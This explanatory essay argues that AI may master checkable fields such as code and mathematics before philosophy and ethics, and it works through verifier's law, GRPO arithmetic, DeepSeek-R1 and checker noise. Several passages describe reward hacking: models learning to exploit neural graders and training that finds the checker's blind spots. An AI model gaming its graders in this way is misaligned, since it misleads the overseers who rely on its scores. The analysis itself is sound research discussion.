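# Why AI might automate engineering faster than philosophy: the argument from checkable feedback

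## The argument and its premises

AI systems have improved much faster in some subjects than in others. One explanation is that they improve fastest at tasks where they can get feedback from something that tells good answers from bad ones reliably, easily and many times over. Researchers call such tasks checkable, or verifiable, and call whatever does the grading the checker, or verifier. A checker can be a suite of tests for a program, an answer key, a proof assistant (software that confirms each step of a formal proof), a person, or another AI model. Some writers infer from this explanation that AI will master programming, mathematics and engineering well before philosophy, ethics and strategy. Some of them add that the interval will be dangerous, because people will have powerful technology before they have the judgement to use it well.

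Suppose a developer wants a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write a program that finds the shortest route between two towns on a road map. The developer can run the program on a few hundred maps whose shortest routes are already known and compare its answers with those routes. The comparison takes a fraction of a second, gives the same result every time and needs no person, so the model can make a million attempts and receive a reliable score on each.

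Now suppose the developer wants an essay on what we owe to people who will live five centuries from now. A competent reader needs perhaps an hour to judge one, so a million essays would take a single reader about 500 working years. Another reader might well give different marks. One philosopher holds that the interests of future people matter as much as ours, another that nobody can owe anything to people whose existence depends on our choices. There is no answer key to settle which is right, so a model trained on readers' marks would learn what those readers liked.

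### How a language model gets its skills

Developers make a language model in stages, and the argument depends on what each stage can teach. In the first stage, pretraining, they feed an enormous body of text to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next word of each passage, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the word the author wrote more likely. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any kind of writing, including a philosophy paper. The text provides an excellent check on these predictions, but it shows only what somebody wrote, so a bad argument is as useful as a good one for practicing prediction.

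After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the model acts, a reward function assigns the result a score, or reward, and training changes the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and earlier programs used it to master Go and chess.

The scores for language models first came from people, who compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. One speaker in *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a podcast interview with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of the AI company Anthropic, said this method brought models closer to what people wanted. But it did not necessarily make them better at hard problems, because people judge answers poorly and are swayed by things like length. Checking a mathematical result or running a program's tests gives a much cleaner signal.

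Training on signals of that kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model learns by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can grade as right or wrong. In a year-end review excerpted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described this method as the major new training stage that developers added in 2025. He wrote that models trained this way spontaneously developed strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations.

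Pretraining covers every subject people have written a lot about, but training on checked answers covers only subjects for which someone can build a checker. SemiAnalysis judged that reinforcement learning on language models had worked best in those subjects, such as code and mathematics. A model's ability in philosophy therefore comes from imitation, the ratings of people or other models, and whatever carries over from its training on code and proofs.

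### The premises

As a chain, the argument has five premises, with an interim conclusion after the fourth.

1. Models improve at a task in proportion to how well a checker can grade their answers.
2. Code, mathematics and much of engineering are checkable, while philosophy, ethics and strategy mostly are not.
3. Skill that a model gains on checkable tasks transfers only partly to the others.
4. Substitutes for a good checker, such as human ratings or marks from another model, are weaker teachers.

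   *So AI's competence in philosophy, ethics and strategy lags behind its competence in code, mathematics and engineering.*

5. Safe use of powerful AI needs competence in philosophy, ethics and strategy, so the lag is dangerous.

Premise 1 comes almost word for word from Jason Wei, who had worked on language models at Google and OpenAI. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He gives no unit for verifiability, so "proportional" can only mean that one rises with the other. He reasons that with a fast and reliable checker, a model can take many training steps, and each step carries a lot of information about what worked.

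Wei's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular, so the record consists almost entirely of checkable tasks. It can show that AI solves those tasks quickly, but not that AI solves uncheckable ones more slowly, which is the comparison the argument needs. Wei also makes a bolder prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. The argument doesn't need this prediction, because a difference in speed is enough for philosophy to lag behind engineering.

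The words "much" and "mostly" in premise 2 matter because how easily work can be checked varies within fields as well as between them. Wei points out that any layperson can quickly see whether a website works, although a team may need years to write it. Anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Parts of philosophy, especially formal logic, are close to mathematics in how easily they can be checked. Strategy varies too. A chess player learns the result of a plan within hours and can play again tomorrow, whereas a government that chooses an alliance gets one attempt, waits decades for the outcome and never sees what the alternative would have brought.

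The argument depends most on premise 3. If a model could learn careful reasoning from proofs and apply all of it to ethics, nobody would need a checker for ethics, and premises 1 and 2 could both be true without philosophy lagging behind engineering. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks where else, beyond mathematics and coding, a machine can grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in the graded areas will spill over into the rest. Her questions correspond to premises 2 and 3, and she treats both as open. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, a post of November 2025, is not confident of the spillover. He writes that ability at an unverifiable task has to come from generalization, "fingers crossed", or from weaker means such as imitation.

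AI companies' spending also bears on this. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, such as one to teach a model to navigate a web browser and another to teach it to write financial models in Excel. He takes this as a reason to doubt that a system that learns as people do is close, since such a system would pick up these skills on the job. The practice does suggest that companies don't expect a model to learn browsing just from training on mathematics. But this is weak evidence, because a company might pay for direct practice that is cheap and dependable even if much of the skill would have transferred without it.

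Someone who accepts the first three premises could still object that developers will train on philosophy with the best graders they can find, such as expert readers, models that mark against a list of criteria, or debates between models with a person as judge. Premise 4 is the reply that such graders may help, but less than a test suite does. The Anthropic interview gives one reason to believe this about ordinary human ratings. Experiments are needed to find out whether better graders have the same weakness.

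The interim conclusion is about relative speed. It can hold even if models improve at philosophy every year and come to outdo most philosophers, as long as they improve faster at engineering. It also depends on an unstated assumption that developers will not make up the difference through extra effort. A company that spent ten times as much on ethical reasoning as on code might narrow the gap even without good ways to check the answers. But customers pay for code, and it is hard to see who would fund ethical reasoning on that scale.

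Premises 1 to 4 concern how machines learn, and experiments on models can help test them. Premise 5 concerns what people will do with machines and what they need to know to do it safely. It depends on the length of the lag as well as its existence. If philosophical competence (the ability to reason well about questions with no agreed method of settling them) arrived six months after superhuman engineering, the harm might be slight, but a delay of thirty years could do much more harm.

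### Two lines of descent

The worry about safety came first, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography (and a different person from Jason Wei), was already voicing it in 2016. That September, in the post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) criticised a proposal for machines that infer what people want by watching how they behave. He argued that such a machine would have to do moral philosophy exactly as a human would, and do it well. In the discussion of the post, another researcher remarked that few people expected AI assistance to help moral philosophy less than other activities. Dai replied that this possibility was what worried him. He said AI had helped earliest with whatever people understand in computational terms, such as scientific calculation, mathematical proof and chess. Moral philosophy would be among the last to benefit,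 because it was hard to understand what people are doing when they work out their values, "or even how to recognize a correct solution to this problem".

In the same exchange, Paul Christiano, who researches methods for controlling AI, called this worry "technology outpacing philosophy". He granted that AI might speed up physical technology and philosophy by different amounts, but he suspected that Dai overestimated the difference. He tentatively thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest harm over the next century or so of human experience. He also wanted researchers to treat the matter separately from the problem of keeping AI under control.

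Dai (2019) returned to the subject in February 2019 in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, and took it further that month in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. Dai cared about it because he thought a powerful AI that acted on wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste value on an astronomical scale. He contrasted philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute. At that point, though, he expected machine learning to struggle with philosophy mainly because there were too few examples of new philosophical ideas to train on, and because the shifts in a philosopher's thinking that produce the next idea are invisible from outside. The lack of a grader was a lesser reason. He thought a model might most plausibly learn to judge existing arguments.

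Feedback became central to the argument in January 2024, when Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compared AI's trouble with philosophy to image generators' trouble with hands, which they drew with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai listed causes that the two problems share, including scarce good examples and a great deal of useless material. But he thought hands were fixable in the long run because anybody can recognise a bad one at a glance, which gives developers quick and easy feedback, and because developers can take more photographs whenever they need them. Philosophy had none of these advantages. He complained that more people were visibly working on AI's hands than on its philosophical reasoning. He later commented that generated hands had become a lot better, as his account predicted, although leading models still miscounted the fingers in a picture he showed them.

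The machine-learning line of argument has an early ancestor in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that the key to a successful AI is that it can tell for itself whether it is working correctly, since otherwise a person has to assess and repair it. He was advising his field on how to build AI, and Wei wrote in the same spirit 24 years later, once reinforcement learning had begun to work on language models in general. From verifier's law, Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

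Karpathy reached the same prediction by looking at the job market. He suggests that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether a machine can verify the result, because an AI can then practise by starting again, making many attempts and receiving an automatic reward for each. He expects AI to improve rapidly at such tasks, possibly surpassing top experts. Its progress is slower in creative work, strategic work and work that needs context and common sense.

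Both men were forecasting capabilities. Neither mentions philosophy or ethics, and neither treats the unevenness as a hazard; Wei ends with "What an exciting future to consider." Somebody can accept their forecast and reject premise 5, for example by sharing Christiano's low estimate of the harm from philosophical error. The safety worry could also hold even if verifier's law is false, since philosophy might still fall behind for the reasons Dai gave in 2019, or because nobody pays for it.

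The argument takes its first four premises mainly from the machine-learning line of work and its fifth from Dai. The two had merged into a single question by June 2026, when the research organisation Forethought introduced an interview with Dai by asking whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs will inevitably "lag dangerously behind" their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

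When the two lines of argument are joined, checkability also affects whether people can tell that an AI is bad at philosophy. One commenter on Dai's 2024 post doubted that poor philosophy in AI was a pressing problem, because people would notice it and would not hand power to systems they knew to be incompetent, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But incompetence is visible in mathematics because the proofs fail. If premise 2 is true and philosophy is hard to check, the same difficulty that slows a model's training also hides how little it has learned, and people might hand over decisions without knowing that the model was incompetent. The commenter conceded that this version of the worry was more plausible, but saw no reason to think it worse than other problems of evaluation, such as economic policies that look good and are bad. Dai answered that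 a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. Forethought has since devoted part of another podcast episode to whether anybody could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own level.

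## What makes an answer checkable

A task is checkable if a checker can give better answers better grades, do so quickly and cheaply, and grade the millionth answer as reliably as the first. This depends on the checker available, so an uncheckable task can become checkable after an engineer spends a week writing tests for it.

Wei breaks checkability down into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
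- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Objective truth and low noise are easy to confuse. Everyone agrees that a sorting program should return its list in order, so the task has objective truth. But the check is noisy if it only tries lists of three numbers, because it can pass a program that fails on lists of four. The term "objective truth" also overstates what Wei describes, which is agreement, since people can agree and be wrong.

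Continuous reward matters least of the five properties. According to Wei, virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the other four, but most lack continuous reward because their answers are either right or wrong. A developer can get a finer score by averaging over many problems, so that a model that solves 62 out of 100 ranks above one that solves 55.

Karpathy gives three conditions for the setting in which an AI practises. It must be resettable (the AI can start a new attempt), efficient (the AI can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score any attempt). "Efficient" covers the same ground as Wei's speed and scalability. "Rewardable" overlaps with objective truth and low noise but is a weaker requirement, because an automatic score can measure the wrong thing. For example, Karpathy lists the time people spend watching videos as a verifiable quantity.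 A website can measure that time to the second, and a program can learn to increase it, whether or not the viewers are glad they watched.

Wei's list doesn't require a task to be resettable, meaning that it can be tried again. This condition matters for actions in the world, because a general can't refight a battle, but it is trivial for written answers, since a model can always write another.

### Cheap checks, late checks and missing checks

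People who call a task "easy to verify" may mean that checking an answer takes little work, or that it takes less work than producing one. A computer adds two 900-digit numbers almost instantly, so it can check a million such sums quickly. But it checks each sum by doing the addition again, which takes as much work as the original, so Wei classes this task as nearly symmetric. If a theorem takes a mathematician ten years to prove and referees one year to check, checking is ten times faster than proving, but still far too slow to give a model a million grades.

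Wei named his essay after the "asymmetry of verification", his term for the gap between the effort of producing an answer and the effort of checking it, but none of his five properties concerns the effort of producing one. In training, the effort of checking matters most, because the developer has to check every attempt. The gap matters when people delegate work, since an employer gains nothing from a machine's report if checking it takes as long as writing it.

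Some checks are decisive but slow, such as a trial that follows dieters for decades to see whether they live longer. Researchers can get a result sooner by measuring something that changes faster, such as blood pressure, but that result is less reliable because it depends on how closely blood pressure is linked to long life.

Other answers can never be checked, such as a government's choice of one alliance over another. If a check is only delayed, a model can eventually practise on old cases with known outcomes, but records of decisions like this one don't show whether the choice was right.

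### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, according to how well people can judge the answers. They borrow the idea from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

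A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Almost anybody can tell whether a photograph has a bus in it, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a photograph of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues put most writing in the same group, since people can give a model dependable feedback on prose without being able to define good prose. They worry about hard-to-supervise tasks, the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

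The word "systematically" matters because a developer can average out errors that vary from one grader to the next. If each of 25 graders independently marks an answer wrongly 30% of the time, their majority verdict will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if all 25 share a misconception, the majority will repeat the resulting error, and adding more graders with the same misconception won't help.

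Shared misconceptions can last for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. They abandoned this idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. A machine trained in 1880 on physicists' consensus would have learned to answer that the aether exists, and the task would have satisfied Wei's definition of objective truth. Bowkis and colleagues explain that physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test, so later work exposes earlier mistakes. They consider this correction weaker in psychology, where researchers can rarely verify a hypothesis with high confidence.

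A crisp task, one with a clear criterion for success, can still be poor for training if the result takes too long to arrive. Engineers would agree on whether a bridge had stood for a century, but they would have to wait a hundred years to find out.

### Six cases

The table below applies Wei's five properties to six cases. Wei did not mark these cases, and a reader could dispute several marks. The bridge has two rows because engineers check a design once by simulating it and again by building it.

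| Case | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A function with unit tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if the tests are thorough | Partly: share of tests passed |
| A computer-checked proof | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | No: valid or invalid |
| A bridge design, simulated | Mostly | Partly: minutes to hours | Yes, at a cost | Partly | Yes |
| The same bridge, built | Mostly | No: years | No | Partly | Partly |
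| A claim that a diet lengthens life | Yes | No: decades | No | Partly | Yes |
| A one-off national strategy | Partly | No: decades | No | No | No |
| An argument in population ethics | No | No: about an hour | Barely | No | No |

The proof has the cleanest check, but the check covers only the statement that somebody typed into the proof assistant. If that person mistranslated the theorem, a proof that passes will prove something else. Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. They cover only a sample of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

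Bridge designs are harder to check than code or mathematics, though engineering is often listed with them as a checkable subject. A simulation is a usable check because it can calculate the stresses in ten thousand candidate designs and rank them by weight or cost, but it covers only what the engineers put into it. The soil may be softer than the survey suggested, the contractor may pour bad concrete, or the wind may act on the deck in a way that nobody modelled. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a gale in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the twisting it caused. Building a bridge is a better check, but it tests only one design every few years, and it is still incomplete because a bridge that has stood for ten years may not have met its worst flood. More generally, Wei attributes the faster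 progress of the digital world over the physical one to speed of iteration.

The diet claim can be judged objectively, because researchers can count deaths. Checking it is slow, though, and the results are somewhat noisy because people in trials cheat on their diets and drop out. A national strategy is even harder to check, because citizens agree that peace and prosperity are good but not on how much of one to give up for the other, and because the outcome depends on luck and other governments as well as on the plan.

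Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks how to compare futures containing different numbers of different people. Its row is the weakest in the table. A computer can sometimes check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but nobody has a comparable check for the premises. The table shows that an argument in population ethics takes less time to mark than a diet, but that mark is only one reader's opinion.

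### Is checking easier than producing?

In some fields, checking an answer may be no easier than coming up with one, although many people assume otherwise. If checking were always easier, that would help anyone who wants AI to do philosophy, since people could tell good arguments from bad even when they couldn't have written them.

The assumption that answers can be easier to check than to find has some backing in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is, roughly speaking, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Large sudokus belong to NP because a completed grid takes only a moment to check, even though finding the solution can take an enormous search. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

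In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the inference from NP problems to problems in general. NP problems are defined as those whose solutions are easy to verify, so the comparison suggests only that checking is easier than producing when answers are easy to check. Wentworth finds this much less impressive.

His counterexample is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever. Anybody can write a program that finishes, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it finishes. Suppose such a method existed. A programmer could then write a program that applies the method to its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The method would be wrong about that program, so it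 can't exist. The newsletter *Computer Things* describes a broader result, Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for answering any non-trivial question about what programs do. For example, nobody can build a perfect bug finder, though a tool for a narrow class of programs may work well.

One commenter compared Wentworth's example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to meet that requirement with a twelve-inch pile, but hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches meets it. A person handed the borderline pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a person who asked for a program that finishes can reject any program that doesn't obviously finish. Another commenter said the producer should supply a proof with the program, so that the checker can send back anything whose proof is too hard to follow.

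Wentworth answered that asking for another try fails against an adversary. Checking is hard in his example because the checker has to work for every possible input, and someone who wants to deceive will look for an input that fools both the checker and the person behind it. He thought everyday experience makes checking seem easier than it is because people delegate the jobs that are easy to check. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. He added that secure software is easier to write than to verify.

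The first commenter conceded that proving arbitrary software secure is harder than writing secure software, but denied that this matters for delegating work to AI, because a meaningful chance of catching fraud is often enough. He argued that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out, so one AI could search for flaws and people could confirm them. He asked for an example of a flaw that stays hard to confirm even once pointed out. Wentworth replied that people mostly wouldn't notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare, and suggested looking at a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs. The commenter answered that he had looked at results from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone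 explained them. A third participant noted that a list of confirmed flaws, however long, doesn't establish that no others remain.

The two sides disagree more about how many errors a checker must catch than about computation. Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one if a few misses are tolerable and the producer is honest. Checking loses this advantage when a single miss would be disastrous or when the producer searches for the checker's blind spots. Training can amount to such a search without any intention to deceive, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that fooled the checker.

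Checking an answer can be harder than producing it even without an adversary or a worst case. Another commenter on Wentworth's post suggested numbers that are the product of two primes. Producing one only takes multiplying two large primes, but to check someone else's, a computer has to find the factors, which is very hard for large numbers. The producer could make the check easy by handing over the two primes, so the difficulty of checking depends partly on how much of the working comes with the answer. Wei's own examples are more ordinary. Following someone else's data-processing code closely enough to be sure it works can take as long as writing it from scratch, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. If an essay makes forty factual claims and each takes ten minutes to look up, checking them takes almost seven hours. Wei quotes Brandolini's law,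 an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

Even the formal version of the claim has conditions. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared using a computer to find true statements about a program with using it to check proposed statements. They proved that the two jobs are equivalent when the list of possible statements is finite. A machine that can check statements can then find the true ones by going through the list. Their result concerns what a computer can do at all, even if going through the list takes centuries, whereas the difference between P and NP concerns what it can do quickly.

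The argument from checkable feedback doesn't depend on the general claim, only on the weaker claim that checks are good in some subjects and bad in others. Exceptions to the general claim even support the argument, because they are evidence against the idea that people could train a model in any subject just by judging what it writes.

### Paying for the check in advance

Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. With an answer key, anyone can check a final answer in a mathematics competition at a glance. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of test cases can check it in moments, and the programming-practice site Leetcode relies on such tests.

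Tests save human work because people can write them once and reuse them on every attempt. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours writing tests for a problem and a model then makes a million attempts at it. That comes to less than a twentieth of a second of human work per attempt. Reading every attempt instead, at half an hour each, would take people 500,000 hours.

Checking an answer works well only when somebody can say in advance what a right answer looks like. The organisers of a mathematics competition have already solved the problem, and an engineer testing a program must know what it should do. Mathematical proofs that a program is correct have the same requirement, according to *Program Verification* (2007), a set of teaching notes. These proofs cover every input, while tests cover only some, but somebody must first state formally what the program may assume and what it must deliver.

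A problem can have all five properties even if nobody knows the answer. One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. No person has solved this problem, but a computer can score attempts at it by confirming that a proposed arrangement fits and measuring the outer hexagon.

Preparing answers in advance sometimes helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles most answers, but someone still has to look up a player who isn't on it. Preparation helps more when results take a long time to arrive. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on research projects that people completed after the model's training data ends, because the results are known but the model hasn't seen them. A developer could do the same with medical trials. There are no such results to collect for a government's choice of alliance,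 and nobody could write an answer key for population ethics without first settling the subject.

### Older versions of the idea

Psychologists asked a similar question about people well before developers began training language models on checked answers. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career exposing faulty intuitions, and Gary Klein much of his studying good ones, such as those of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. People develop trustworthy intuition if two conditions hold. The environment must be "high-validity", with stable links between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also be able to learn those links through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

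Fire commanders and nurses in intensive care for newborns largely meet both conditions, but long-term political forecasters don't. Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study found that highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein cite this study, conclude that the task was impossible, and treat such forecasting as a zero-validity environment.

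Feedback can mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was causing the disease he predicted. Each confirmation made him more confident.

Kahneman and Klein's second condition closely resembles Wei's demand for fast checks with little noise. Their first, that there are regularities to learn, has no equivalent among his five properties, and it exposes a weakness in verifier's law. With a file of past share prices, a computer can grade a million predictions of the next day's price in seconds, against undisputed results. This task has every property on Wei's list, yet Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can learn it from public information, because the price would already reflect anything useful. Wei's prediction that AI will solve all easily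 checked tasks excludes impossible ones, but his claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability does not. Checkability lets a model learn whatever regularities exist, so it can't be the only thing that determines how fast AI automates a task.

Machines can still be of some use where regularities are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared the judgement of professionals, mostly in psychology and medicine, with that of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. The formulas gained from applying weak clues consistently. But building a formula requires, among other things, "a reliable and measurable criterion" and a body of similar cases, and a one-off national strategy has neither.

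All this evidence concerns quick intuitive judgement, so it can't settle whether philosophers' slow, explicit reasoning also needs feedback. But it is relevant to the people who would grade an AI's strategic advice. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that professionals are prone to overconfidence when the feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A grader with thirty years of experience in such a field may sound sure without having learned much.

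In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2024, a year before Wei's essay, the economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. In hard-to-learn tasks, many context-dependent factors affect the right decision, and there is no objective measure of the outcome. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He argued that even this could be too high, because the early evidence came from easy-to-learn tasks.

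Acemoglu's category of hard-to-learn work combines two obstacles that can occur separately: dependence on context and the lack of a measurable outcome. A mechanic repairing an unusual machine needs a great deal of context, but can check the repair by trying to start the machine. An argument in population ethics may need no local knowledge and still have no measurable outcome. Karpathy also puts tasks that depend on context among those that lag. If AI turns out to be slow at the work Acemoglu calls hard to learn, missing context might explain the delay as well as missing checks could.

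## How training on checked answers works, and its record in code and mathematics

Premise 1, that models improve at a task in proportion to how well a checker can grade their answers, rests partly on how the training works. Most openly published reasoning models learned through group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Its arithmetic can be done by hand, and it shows that the premise depends on two unstated conditions. The model must already succeed sometimes, and the checker must not make mistakes that the model can learn to exploit.

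### One round of training

A round of GRPO has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. Chance plays a part in its choice of each word, so the answers differ.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how that answer did compared with the rest of its group.
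4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

The formula for the third step is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the two right answers more likely and the reasoning in the six wrong ones slightly less likely.

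Rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation so that they never divide by zero.)

The zero matters most for hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time, so most rounds on that problem are wasted. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems just beyond a model's reach, where it has most to gain, are the ones most likely to give it no signal. Partial credit would help, because better failures would still get a higher reward than worse ones. Wei's fifth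 property, continuous reward, may therefore matter more in training than in benchmarks.

The full method also limits how much the model can change. It caps the credit any one answer can receive in a single update, and it penalizes the model as its answers drift from those of an earlier copy.

The checker usually evaluates only the final answer, so a chain of reasoning that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out receives the same reward as a sound one.

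### DeepSeek-R1

The method became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it had trained a model called R1-Zero. The researchers started from a model that had only been pretrained and showed it no worked solutions by people. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each update used 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers.

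Programs graded every answer, comparing final answers to mathematics problems with an answer key and running code against test cases. They gave a second, equally weighted reward to answers that put the reasoning and the result in the required places. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using another neural network as a grader for these tasks because they had observed that models learn to exploit such graders during long training.

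R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer. It began to check its own steps and try alternative approaches, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly rose partway through training. Nobody had trained it to do any of this directly, but longer reasoning led to more right answers, which earned rewards.

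Better models have long since surpassed these scores, but few companies have published as much about how a model performed with checkers of different quality. Software engineering was one of R1's weak spots. Running a software project's tests takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks and reported no huge improvement over its previous model. On short competition problems, which a machine can test quickly, the finished R1 reached the 96th percentile on the programming site Codeforces. Both kinds of task involve code that can be tested, so the speed of checking is a plausible reason for the difference, as premise 1 would predict. But the tasks also differ in length and difficulty, which could also explain the difference.

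DeepSeek had no reliable checker for tasks such as writing, so it trained R1 on examples prepared by people and then with a reward from a model trained to predict which of two answers is better. The last training stage included this reward in only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because using it for longer risked reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure.

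Even so, R1's scores for general helpfulness rose sharply in that stage, from 75.6 to 92.3 on one benchmark and from 62.1 to 87.6 on another. This seems to count against premise 1, because training with a weak checker appears to have improved the model a great deal in a short time. But another AI model does the grading on at least the first of these benchmarks, so the rise may partly come from R1 learning to write answers that AI graders score highly.

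DeepSeek's researchers reached much the same conclusion six months before Wei. They expected machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex the task is for humans. They thought the lack of feedback "may hinder progress" where a reliable reward is hard to build.

### What a checker's mistakes do

Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at some kind of problem are right, and two checkers each grade the same 10,000 attempts. The good checker passes 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, while the poor checker passes 70% and 30%.

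| | Right answers passed (of 500) | Wrong answers passed (of 9,500) | Share of rewards that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good checker | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| Poor checker | 350 | 2,850 | 11% |

Even the good checker gives about one reward in six to a wrong answer, because wrong answers are much more common than right ones. With the poor checker, almost nine rewards in ten go to wrong answers, but a model may still be able to learn from it.

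If the mistakes are random, however, the model can learn. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses GRPO mathematically and finds that whether the model improves or gets worse depends only on J, the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. J is 0.98 for the good checker and 0.40 for the poor one. When J is above zero, a right answer is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, so right answers have the higher average advantage and become more common over time. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse.

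The size of J affects how fast the model learns. In their formula, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The gap is about 4.2 for the good checker and 0.86 for the poor one, so learning starts nearly five times slower with the poor checker.

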